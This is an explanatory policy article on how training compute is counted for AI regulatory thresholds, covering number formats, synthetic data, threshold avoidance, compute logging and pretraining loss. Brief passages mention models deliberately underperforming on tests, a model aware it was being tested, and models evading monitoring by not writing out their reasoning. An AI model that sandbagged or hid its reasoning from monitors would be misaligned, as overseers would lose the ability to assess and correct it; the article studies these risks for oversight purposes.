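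The EU can change its threshold more easily than California can. The AI Act lets the Commission adjust the number through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. California's Department of Technology must review the definition of a frontier model every year, starting by January 1, 2027, but it can only send recommendations to the legislature. In its review, the department must consider whether developers can tell before training that a model will be covered and whether outsiders can verify that it is.

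### The European Commission's counting rules

The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. They require developers to count all operations equally, whatever the precision. Developers can estimate the total with the hardware formula or by counting operations from the model's structure. For large dense language models, the second method reduces to 6ND.

The hardware formula in the guidelines uses the chip's "peak theoretical performance" without specifying a number format or excluding sparse peaks. One of the Commission's examples is a language model trained for 370,000 H100-hours. The example assumes 50% utilisation and a peak of 989 trillion operations per second, which is the H100's dense BF16 peak, and the total comes to about 6.5 × 10²³ operations. If the developer had trained in FP8 at the same utilisation, the correct total would be about 1.3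 × 10²⁴. The guidelines explain how to average the peaks of different chip types, but not how to handle a run that mixes formats on one type of chip.

The guidelines' condition for using 6ND also seems to be wrong. 6ND works only when attention takes few operations, which the guidelines assume is true when the number of parameters is much larger than one twelfth of the text length. In the formula from Kaplan and colleagues, the model's width must be much larger than that, not its number of parameters. For texts of 131,072 tokens, one twelfth is about 10,900. Every modern language model has far more parameters than that and so meets the guidelines' condition. But Llama 3.1 405B has a width of only 16,384, and attention adds about 67% to its operations at that length.

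Developers may use any method that is, in their best judgement, accurate to within 30% of the reported estimate. A reported total of 8 × 10²⁴ could therefore correspond to a true total between 5.6 × 10²⁴ and 1.04 × 10²⁵, a range that includes the threshold. The margin covers the 6% difference between the short and detailed counts for Llama 3.1 405B, but not the error from confusing BF16 with FP8 or dense with sparse peaks, either of which changes the total by a factor of two.

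The margin is so wide partly because a developer has to estimate the total before the main pretraining run starts, when utilisation is still a forecast. The developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold. If the first estimate is below 10²⁵, the developer has to keep tracking the total throughout the model's life.

In general, the total includes all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. The guidelines exclude recomputed activations, safety tests, failed experiments and the training of separate reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning. They include the operations used to generate synthetic data, text written by a model, unless the data are publicly accessible. This covers discarded text, so a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 has to count the operations used to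 generate all 100.

Synthetic data can determine whether a model crosses the threshold. Suppose a developer trains a 50-billion-parameter model on 25 trillion tokens. To produce training data for it, the developer used another of its models, with 200 billion parameters, to generate 9 trillion tokens and kept the best 3 trillion.

1. Training takes 6 × (50 × 10⁹) × (25 × 10¹²) = 7.5 × 10²⁴ operations.
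2. Generating text takes only a forward pass, or about 2 operations per parameter per token. The 9 trillion tokens therefore take 2 × (200 × 10⁹) × (9 × 10¹²) = 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations.
3. The total is 1.11 × 10²⁵, which is above the EU threshold.

Counting only the 3 trillion tokens that the developer kept would give a total of 8.7 × 10²⁴ operations. The developer could also publish the synthetic data, which would seem to reduce the total to 7.5 × 10²⁴ without changing the model.

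A company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third as much compute as the original training. For Llama 3.1 405B, that limit would be about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations. If the original model has systemic risk and the company cannot find out or estimate its training compute, the limit is a third of 10²⁵, or 3.3 × 10²⁴. The state laws instead add fine-tuning compute to the original run's total, so a small modification could push a model from just below 10²⁶ to just above it.

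### How the other counting rules differ

The Frontier Model Forum and Erben et al. also count all operations equally, but their rules for several other kinds of compute differ from the Commission's.

| Item | Commission | Erben and colleagues | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating private synthetic data | Included | Excluded if other models could reuse the data | No rule |
| Discarded branches and failed experiments | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
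| Ten models of 10²⁵ operations each, combined into one mixture-of-experts model | 10²⁶ | 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ if trained further together |
| Tolerance | Error of up to 30% | No detailed tracking for up to 20% of operations | Approximations that change the total by less than 5% |

Erben and colleagues exclude reusable synthetic data because an auditor cannot easily tell which model wrote a text, or whether a model wrote it at all. They also want to treat developers that generate data themselves the same as those that buy it. They acknowledge that the exclusion conflicts with the AI Act, whose preamble lists synthetic data generation as part of training compute. In the example above, their rule would give a total of 7.5 × 10²⁴ operations and leave the model below the threshold.

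They do count the operations used to generate data that depend on the current state of the model being trained. Their example is AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned by playing against itself. Choosing each move by searching ahead took about 5.4 × 10¹³ operations, while training on that move took about 10¹¹. Excluding self-play would have left out more than 99% of the operations.

The same principle also counts the answers that a language model generates during reinforcement learning. Generating a token takes about 2 operations per parameter and training on it takes 6, so generation adds only a third to the training operations if the developer trains on each token once. But generation takes up far more of the hardware, as in Beam's reinforcement learning. Suppose four chips generate answers for each chip that updates the model, and the developer applies the training chips' utilisation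 to all of them. If the training operations count as 1 unit, the hardware formula would give a total of 5 units instead of 1.33, which is almost four times too high. A developer using this formula needs a separate utilisation figure for generation.

When processes in different formats share a chip, monitoring tools cannot separate their utilisation, which is another reason why Erben and colleagues advise using the peak of the shortest format. On an H100 running BF16 and FP8, this can at most double the total. On Rubin, a BF16 training run of 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations that shared its chips with FP4 text generation could be counted as 1.05 × 10²⁶, 8.75 times too high, and appear to cross the states' threshold. The advice was reasonable for older chips, but on Rubin it would be better to measure each process separately. When a run uses different formats in successive phases, Erben and colleagues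 recommend using each phase's own peak.

The study also departs from equal counting in one case, BitNet, a design whose weights take up about one bit each, which lets the chip replace multiplications with additions. Erben and colleagues suggest that its training compute could be as low as 0.16ND instead of 6ND, because it uses about 38 times less energy per operation than FP16. But an addition is still an operation, and removing every multiplication would only halve the count to 3ND. If energy determined the count, a BitNet model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, trained on the same data, would count as about 10²⁴ operations and fall below both thresholds.

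The Frontier Model Forum's rules are shorter and leave more to the developer's judgment. If several versions of one foundation model exceed a threshold, the Forum recommends reporting only the best version in each six-month period. It also counts compute separately for models that have never been trained together, such as a chatbot and its safety filter.

Erben and colleagues proposed requiring every developer to report both a hardware-based and a parameter-based estimate and comparing their average with the threshold. They recommend the geometric mean in the main text but the harmonic mean in the annex. For estimates of 8.5 × 10²⁴ and 1.19 × 10²⁵, which differ by the typical factor of 1.4, the geometric mean is 1.006 × 10²⁵ and the harmonic mean is 9.9 × 10²⁴, so the model would cross the EU threshold of 10²⁵ only under the geometric mean. The Commission did not adopt the proposal and accepts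 a single estimate.

### What 10²⁶ operations cost in each format

When operations count equally in every format, the threshold stays the same, but reaching it takes fewer chip-hours as formats get shorter. The next table shows the chip-hours needed for 10²⁶ operations, first at a constant 40% of the dense peak. In the last column, utilisation starts at 40% in BF16 and, as in the earlier forecasts, shorter formats speed up only the 70% of the time spent on matrix multiplication. Reaching 10²⁵ operations takes a tenth as many chip-hours.

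| Chip and format | Chip-hours at 40% utilisation | Chips needed for a 90-day run at 40% | Chip-hours if only matrix work speeds up |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100, BF16 | 223 million | 103,000 | 223 million |
| H100, BF16 | 70 million | 32,500 | 70 million |
| H100, FP8 | 35 million | 16,200 | 46 million |
| B200, BF16 | 31 million | 14,300 | 31 million |
| B200, FP4 | 7.7 million | 3,600 | 15 million |
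| Rubin, BF16 | 17 million | 8,000 | 17 million |
| Rubin, FP4 | 2.0 million | 920 | 6.6 million |

At constant utilisation, reaching a given threshold takes 112 times as many chip-hours on the A100 in BF16 as on Rubin in FP4. Under the more cautious assumption, it takes 34 times as many. Many more companies will therefore be able to afford to reach a threshold that only a few could reach when legislators chose it, even if the threshold stays the same.

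Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated the cost of reaching both thresholds in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (2024). On H100s running in FP8 at 40% utilisation and costing $2 an hour, 10²⁶ operations would take 34.7 million chip-hours and cost $69 million. Adding 50% for bugs and cluster failures raised the estimate to $104 million. Clark put the cost of 10²⁵ operations at about $10 million. The calculation uses half of the datasheet's FP8 peak because that peak includes sparsity, though Clark noted that the datasheet does not make this clear.

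FP8 was a forward-looking assumption in early 2024. In BF16, the same calculation gives about $140 million before the allowance for failures and $210 million after it. Moving to B200s in FP4 would lower Clark's $69 million figure if utilisation stayed constant and a B200 cost less than $9 an hour. If only matrix work sped up, a B200 would have to cost less than about $4.75 an hour.

Some earlier bills combined the operation count with a cost test, so the number format could affect whether a model was covered. California's SB 1047, which never became law, covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports that the first version of New York's RAISE Act had a similar pair of tests. At $2 per H100-hour, a run of just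 over 10²⁶ operations would have met the cost test in BF16 but not in FP8. A developer using FP8 could have run about 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations before spending $100 million. The final laws avoid this problem by replacing the cost test with one based on the developer's revenue.

### Ways to stay below a threshold

Counting operations equally in every number format gives developers near a threshold a reason to use longer formats. For training, a 4-bit operation seems to be worth only 0.6 to 0.7 of a BF16 operation, so a developer could reach the same quality with fewer operations in BF16. For example, if each FP4 operation is worth 1/1.45 of a BF16 one, a developer planning a run of 1.4 × 10²⁶ FP4 operations on B200s could reach the same quality with about 9.7 × 10²⁵ operations in BF16.

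1. The BF16 run needs 1.4 × 10²⁶ / 1.45 ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁵ operations, just below the states' threshold.
2. The FP4 run would take about 20 million chip-hours if only matrix work sped up. The BF16 run takes about 30 million.
3. At an assumed $4 per chip-hour, staying below the threshold costs an extra $37 million or so.

On Rubin, the BF16 run would take about 80% more chip time than the FP4 run, instead of 45% more. The method works only for FP4 runs of up to about 1.45 × 10²⁶ operations, and the exchange rate comes from much smaller models. With FP8, the method could save only a few percent of operations. Moving from BF16 to FP32 would be pointless, because Erben and colleagues expect only a marginal gain in quality and the H100 is about 15 times slower in FP32. For a company with more than $500 million in revenue, publishing a safety framework and paying for an audit would probably cost less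 than $37 million.

A developer can stay below a threshold at lower cost by improving its data, stopping training slightly early or letting the finished model spend more time on each answer. It can also distil a large model into a smaller one by training a "student" to imitate the outputs of a "teacher". The Commission excludes the operations used to train the teacher from the student's total. The state laws partly close this gap, because a company that trains a teacher with more than 10²⁶ operations becomes a frontier developer even if it never releases that model. But a student below 10²⁶ is still not a frontier model and does not need its own transparency report.

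### Objections to training compute as a test

Several objections to the thresholds concern the link between training compute and capability. Epoch AI and writers from Google DeepMind argued in 2025 that this link was weakening. When the EU drafted the AI Act, pretraining made up 90% to 99% of training compute, but newer methods can improve a model more per operation. They compare two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1. GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, while o1, which had extra training in reasoning, scored 77%. Epoch AI estimates that the extra training took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pretraining compute, although OpenAI has not confirmed that o1 was based on GPT-4o.

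All four laws count reinforcement learning, but they give an operation in reasoning training the same weight as one in pretraining, even if it improves the model much more. This matters most when reinforcement learning is a small share of the total. Epoch AI reported that the compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months. At that rate, reasoning training that made up a tenth of the total would match pretraining within months, and further growth would noticeably raise the total. But a small model that improved greatly with little extra training would still fall below the thresholds.

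Distillation is a stronger objection in principle. DistilBERT, an early student model, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% of the teacher's training compute. However, the teacher must also process the student's training data, and those operations seem to fall under the Commission's general rule. Erben and colleagues explicitly count them. For a student with 50 billion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens, 6ND gives 6 × 10²⁴ operations. A teacher with 400 billion active parameters adds 1.6 × 10²⁵ if it processes every token, which takes the total well above the EU threshold. If it processes only a tenth of the tokens, the total is 7.6 × 10²⁴, which is below the threshold.

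Epoch AI also points out that a model can do more when it has tools such as web search, which add nothing to its training compute. Erben and colleagues consider compute used after training to be outside the scope of a threshold for developers. Their position is consistent, but a regulator still needs another way to cover models that become more capable after training. In the EU, the Commission can designate models below 10²⁵ operations. California's legislators deliberately excluded models below the compute threshold when they narrowed SB 53, according to a later California State Assembly analysis.

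Algorithmic progress is the biggest problem for a fixed threshold. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, a capability that takes 10²⁶ training operations today will take 10²⁵ in about 15 months. Erben and colleagues reply that a threshold should identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models at any time, not track a fixed level of capability. Developers have usually put their efficiency gains into larger runs, so the most capable models have tended to be the largest. But Anthropic has said that some record-setting Claude models took fewer than 10²⁶ operations, which weakens this reply because total compute no longer reliably identifies the leading models.

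Training compute has practical advantages that test scores lack. A developer can estimate it before training, when no model exists to test, and an auditor with access to the records can check it afterwards. A developer can also deliberately make a model underperform on a test. Epoch AI and its co-authors therefore suggest using compute to decide which models deserve closer examination, and using other evaluations to measure what those models can do.

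### Whether to raise or lower the line

Erben and colleagues recommended raising the EU threshold to 10²⁶ because they thought 10²⁵ would cover too many older models that posed little systemic risk. They projected anywhere from 25 to 2,007 models above 10²⁵ between August 2025 and August 2026. Crowell & Moring reports a projection of about 30 models above 10²⁶ by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Such projections depend on estimates of undisclosed training runs, and Anthropic's disclosure suggests that some of those estimates are too high.

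In 2026, Anthropic recommended lowering the American threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ operations. Its own models illustrate why, since most of those released that year would not count as frontier models under the state laws. The lower threshold would also match the EU's and would cover Llama 3.1 405B, which took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train, but not the pretraining runs of DeepSeek-V3 or Beam, which each took about 3.3 × 10²⁴.

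Covering too many models is less of a concern in the American states than in the EU, because the states have a revenue test and the EU's presumption does not. A BF16 run of 10²⁵ operations on H100s costs only about $14 million at Clark's hourly price, so many companies could reach that threshold. But the states' revenue test would still exempt smaller companies from the heavier duties, leaving them to publish basic transparency reports and report serious incidents.

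A lower threshold would also make the number format matter less for many leading models. Suppose a regulator estimates a model's training total at 6 × 10²⁵ operations but does not know whether the developer used BF16 or FP8. If the estimate is off by a factor of two, the true total could be 3 × 10²⁵ or 1.2 × 10²⁶. Both are above 10²⁵, so with that threshold the regulator would not need to know the format. With a threshold of 10²⁶, whether the law applied could depend on the format.

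## Candidate compute measures compared on one training run

A law or forecast could measure a training run by counting operations, by weighting each operation by its bits, or by the chip time, energy or money the run takes. The table shows how far these measures differ for the earlier example of 25,000 H100s running for 90 days, using the H100's 700-watt power limit and Clark's price of $2 per chip-hour. In the last column, FP8 speeds up only matrix multiplication, which takes 70% of the BF16 training time, so utilisation falls to 31%.

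| Unit | BF16 at 40% utilisation | FP8 at 40% | FP8 at 31% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-counted operations | 7.7 × 10²⁵ | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 1.2 × 10²⁶ |
| Bit-weighted operations | 1.23 × 10²⁷ | 1.23 × 10²⁷ | 9.5 × 10²⁶ |
| Chip-hours | 54 million | 54 million | 54 million |
| Rated chip energy | 38 gigawatt-hours | 38 gigawatt-hours | 38 gigawatt-hours |
| Rental cost | $108 million | $108 million | $108 million |

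The bit-weighted total extends the hardware formula by one factor:

bit-weighted total = chips × seconds × peak rate × utilisation × bits per number

On the H100, moving from BF16 to FP8 doubles the peak and halves the bit width, so the total stays at 1.23 × 10²⁷ if utilisation doesn't change. If utilisation falls to 31%, the total drops by 23%, even though the same chips ran for the same time.

The last three rows are constant only because the table fixes the hardware and the time. They change if the model is fixed instead. Suppose a developer plans a model that needs 7.7 × 10²⁵ operations and switches from BF16 to FP8. The bit-weighted total halves, as in the earlier Llama example. At 31% utilisation, the FP8 run takes 35 million chip-hours instead of 54 million, and energy and cost fall in proportion. The model would be about as capable as before, and of the five units, only the equal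 count would also stay the same.

### A chip whose rate does not double

Rubin's FP8 peak is about 4.4 times its BF16 peak, so the two factors no longer cancel. About 6,180 Rubin chips have the same BF16 peak as 25,000 H100s. The next table shows the totals for both sets of chips over 90 days.

| Format on Rubin | Operations at 40% utilisation | Bit-weighted | Operations if only matrix work speeds up | Bit-weighted |
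|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 7.7 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 × 10²⁷ | 7.7 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 × 10²⁷ |
| FP8 | 3.4 × 10²⁶ | 2.7 × 10²⁷ | 1.7 × 10²⁶ | 1.3 × 10²⁷ |
| FP4 | 6.7 × 10²⁶ | 2.7 × 10²⁷ | 2.0 × 10²⁶ | 8.1 × 10²⁶ |

At constant utilisation, the bit-weighted total more than doubles when the developer switches from BF16 to FP8 or FP4. With the more realistic utilisation, it rises by 9% in FP8 and falls by a third in FP4. The FP8 total stays close to the BF16 total only because Rubin's extra FP8 speed happens to offset the lower utilisation. On Google's v6e, the bit-weighted total errs in the other direction. The chip runs FP8 and BF16 at the same rate, so switching to FP8 would halve the total and leave the number of operations unchanged.

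Bit-weighting also requires knowing what share of a run's operations used each format. In Nvidia's recipe for NVFP4, 16% of the linear layers stay in BF16. If those layers account for 16% of the operations, the average width is 0.84 × 4 + 0.16 × 16 ≈ 5.9 bits, so treating the whole run as 4-bit would understate its bit-weighted total by about a third.

### How the units drift as chips improve

Counting chip-hours requires no assumption about format or utilisation, but a new chip can do more operations in an hour than an old one. The 7.7 × 10²⁵ operations that take 54 million H100-hours in BF16 would take 24 million hours on B300s and 13 million on Rubins, at the same utilisation. A legal limit of 54 million chip-hours would therefore allow about 3.1 × 10²⁶ BF16 operations on Rubins, four times as many as on H100s.

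The energy needed for a given training run changes more slowly as chips improve. At its 1,100-watt limit, the B300 would need 26 gigawatt-hours for the same job, 31% less than the H100. The total also depends on what the developer includes. Counting the rest of the server brings power to 1,275 watts per chip and raises the H100 run from 38 gigawatt-hours to 69. A site's electricity bill would also include cooling and any other work done there. The 38 gigawatt-hours is an estimate that assumes the chips run at their power limit, and they often run below it.

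The cost of the run depends as much on the rental contract as on the amount of computing. At $4 per chip-hour, the run would cost $216 million. A developer that owns its chips pays no rent but must choose how to spread the purchase price over several years. Company accounts show total spending more reliably than the cost of one model. Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. A $108 million run would be about 1% of that.

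### Which unit suits a forecast and which suits a law

| Unit | Effect of a shorter format, for a fixed model | Known before training? | What an auditor needs | Easiest way to lower the figure | Relation to capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-counted operations | None | Yes, from planned parameters and tokens | Training records | Leave out some stages of training | Closest of the five, but weakening |
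| Bit-weighted operations | Falls with the bits | Only once the formats are settled | Training records for each format | Use a shorter format | Undervalues FP8 and FP4 |
| Chip-hours | Falls with the speedup | Roughly | Job logs and invoices | Use faster chips | Useful only within one chip type |
| Rated chip energy | Falls with the speedup | Roughly | Job logs and chip specifications | Use more efficient chips | Weak |
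| Rental cost | Falls with the speedup | Roughly | Invoices or internal accounts | Set a low internal price | Weak |

A forecast of capability should start from a count that treats every operation equally and lists each number format separately. The forecaster can then discount low-precision operations by the exchange rate between formats, and can redo the calculation when better measurements of that rate appear, without collecting the data again. Forecasts of what developers can afford also need chip-hours and prices, which should be kept separate from the operation count.

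A law should use the equal count without the discount. The exchange rate varies with the training recipe and model size, so a developer near the threshold could argue for whichever value kept it under the limit. Bit-weighting would be worse, because a developer that switched from BF16 to FP4 could perform four times as many operations under the same limit.

Chip-hours are still a useful check, because a developer that leaves work out of the operation count would also have to hide the hours it took. If a company reported 2 × 10²⁵ operations in BF16 from 54 million H100-hours, the implied utilisation would be only 10%. That is possible, but an auditor should ask whether the chips also did work that was not counted.

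### Logging chip-hours across a whole company

Measuring one run at a time leaves out the experiments that make later runs more efficient. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose accounting for everything an AI company's chips do. They aim to slow AI development by moving chips away from "capabilities R&D", the work that makes models more capable.

1. The company logs the chip-hours, chip type, time and user of every job, along with details such as its code and data.
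2. It converts the hours to a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, and classifies each job by whether it improves capabilities. It also estimates how much capacity was idle.
3. It publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks, together with its chip-conversion ratios, an estimated error rate and descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects from outside capabilities R&D.
4. An outside auditor checks the report.

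In one example, a company cuts the share of its compute used for capabilities R&D from 64% to 19% and raises the share used to serve customers from 19% to 51%. A formula in Tadepalli (2026), *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, gives a rough estimate of the effect. It treats software progress as proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times R&D compute to the power 0.45. With the same labour, the cut would slow progress to (19/64)^0.45, or about 58% of its former rate. Tadepalli's analysis supports regulating a company's R&D compute, which a threshold for single training runs does not limit.

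The problem of number formats returns with the common unit, which Larsen and Dean (2026) call "quality-adjusted GPU-hours" in the version on their blog. The result can depend on how the hours are adjusted. For example, a company might use 1 million Rubin-hours for capabilities R&D and 10 million H100-hours for serving customers.

| Basis for converting Rubin-hours | H100-hours per Rubin-hour | Share of capabilities R&D |
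|---|---|---|
| Dense BF16 peak | 4.0 | 29% |
| Dense 8-bit peak | 8.8 | 47% |
| Best dense format | 17.7 | 64% |

If the company used the same mix of chips for both activities, the share would not depend on the ratio. But companies may well give their newest chips to research, and a company under a cap would prefer the lowest ratio. Outsiders can use a published ratio to redo the calculation only if the company also publishes its hours by chip type.

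Dean and Larsen do not think the basic version is robust enough to verify a slowdown. They worry most about companies using outside computing power or misclassifying capabilities work. They estimate that with further safeguards, the error could be about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. A poorly chosen conversion ratio could easily cause a larger error.

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced compute allocation as one of three measures, alongside AI's share of research work and the oversight of AI agents. From July 13 to 20, safety work used about 6% of the company's R&D compute and AI-driven research about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). These figures are shares, so they do not show Anthropic's total compute, and a single week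 may not be typical. Wheatley's *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (2026) reports that Anthropic calls compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal data, which would make the shares easier to trust.

### Tracking chips by more than their operation rate

One conversion ratio per chip may not be enough, even with an agreed number format. The H20 has 15% of the H100's BF16 peak but 119% of its memory bandwidth. An H20-hour is therefore worth about 0.15 H100-hours when arithmetic is the limit, as in most training. It can be worth up to 1.19 H100-hours when memory bandwidth is the limit, such as when a model generates text for a few users. A company that used H20s to generate answers for reinforcement learning could understate that work by a factor of eight by applying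 the training ratio.

Memory bandwidth figures depend on which memory is counted. Groq's LPU, a chip for running models, keeps its data in on-chip memory and has no high-bandwidth memory. A statistic that covers only high-bandwidth memory would give it a bandwidth of zero, although its on-chip memory is many times faster than a B200's external memory. For large training runs, the speed of the links between chips matters too. A sensible log would record the chip type and leave the conversion to a separate table, with one ratio for training and another for text generation. Researchers could then correct the ratios without changing the log.

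### Pretraining loss as an alternative

Regulators could also measure the result of training rather than its inputs. Pretraining loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. If a model gives the correct token a probability of 1/2 in one place and 1/8 in another, the losses are 0.69 and 2.08. Their average is 1.39, so the perplexity is 4, which is equivalent to uncertainty among four equally likely tokens.

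In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the company's loss figures and argued for using loss to compare developers and inform shared safety standards. Kaplan summarises the plan as a series of common limits that developers would not cross until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis from the evaluation organisation METR, covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on text from OpenAI's own codebase. It finds that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. METR's estimates of the acceleration range from four to ten times, but scores on capability tests did not speed up nearly as much. Radar Digital reports that researchers disagree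 on why.

Loss avoids most of the difficulties of counting operations because it needs no rule for number formats, sparsity or recomputation. If low precision harms a model's predictions, the loss rises. Loss also reflects better algorithms and data, which an operation count does not measure. Before training, though, a developer can only predict the loss, and an auditor needs access to the model and to text that was not in its training data.

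Comparing models from two developers is harder. Suppose one model splits a passage into 25 tokens with an average loss of 2.0, and another splits it into 20 tokens with an average loss of 2.5. Both have a total loss of 50 and predict the passage equally well, but the second looks worse per token. Dividing total loss by the number of characters would fix this, but it would not fix differences in the test text, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, also considers an obstacle to regulation.

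Kaplan replied on December 4 with Anthropic's loss curve. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the post, gives losses of 0.313 for Claude 1, 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 0.225 for an unreleased model from November. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761, but the companies use different data and units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable.

Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but has three objections to using it alone as a limit. The first is that loss doesn't capture the gains from reinforcement learning. The table compares OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

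| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, but their scores rose from 130 to 140.5. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that Kaplan concludes loss tends to set a lower bound on capability but not an upper one.

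In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured this gap in 19 open-weight reasoning models. At a fixed loss, their scores on the Epoch index rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points for the best open models overall. A cap on loss would therefore at most halve the rate of progress. The 95% interval for the share of the original rate that would remain is 35% to 75%. The result was similar for code and web text, which suggests that OpenAI's use of its own code matters less than critics feared. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models. Under a real cap, developers would also put more effort into reinforcement learning than these models' developers did.

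The second objection is that developers could easily make the loss look worse, either by changing how the learning rate falls at the end of training or by training partly on a different objective. Customers do not pay for a low loss, so this need not make the product worse. To lower a capability score without lying about it, developers would have to sell a worse product.

Kaplan also argues that a cap on pretraining could make models less safe, because developers would apply heavier reinforcement learning to smaller models. In Anthropic's automated tests for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19 and the much stronger Fable 5.2 scored 2.67. This evidence is weak, since Fable 5.2 was also the model most aware that it was being tested. Not capping pretraining has a risk too. OpenAI found that models with a lower loss can do more tasks without writing out their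 reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor.

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add capability scores after training, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. He expects a developer could stay at the frontier with training runs below 10²⁶ operations, even without limiting its pace of research. If he is right, operation counts will become a less useful measure of what a model can do. They would still help show what a developer used its computing for, if the developer reports them in enough detail.

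### A sample disclosure record

The record below is for an invented mixture-of-experts model with 400 billion active parameters. The developer used 25,000 H100s for 90 days, pretrained the model on 44 trillion tokens and then applied reinforcement learning.

| Stage | FP8 operations | BF16 operations | H100-hours | Utilisation and denominator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 9.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 48 million | 31% of dense FP8 peak |
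| Generating answers | 8 × 10²³ | 0 | 5 million | 2% of dense FP8 peak |
| Updating the model on answers | 0 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 1 million | 34% of dense BF16 peak |
| Total | 9.6 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 54 million | – |

| Counting convention | Entry |
|---|---|
| Operation | One addition or one multiplication; a fused multiply-add counts as two |
| Method | Nominal operations: 6 per active parameter per training token, 2 per generated token |
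| Attention | Comparisons between tokens left out |
| Format | That of the numbers multiplied, not of the running sum |
| Skipped zeros and recomputed activations | Not counted |
| Generated text | 1 trillion tokens, including 0.5 trillion discarded |
| Failed experiments | Not counted in operations or chip-hours |
| Chip-hours | All hours assigned to the run, including restarts and idle time |
| Chip and dense peaks | H100 SXM; 989 trillion operations per second in BF16, 1,979 trillion in FP8 |
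| Status of figures | Chip-hours measured; operations calculated; split between formats estimated |

Counting operations equally across number formats gives a total of 1.08 × 10²⁶, just above the American states' threshold. A forecaster who prefers bit-weighting can calculate 9.6 × 10²⁶ from the same record. An auditor can multiply the pretraining chip-hours by the FP8 peak and the 31% utilisation, then compare the result, 1.06 × 10²⁶ operations, with 6ND. If the developer had wrongly labelled the utilisation as a share of the BF16 peak, the two results would differ by a factor of two.
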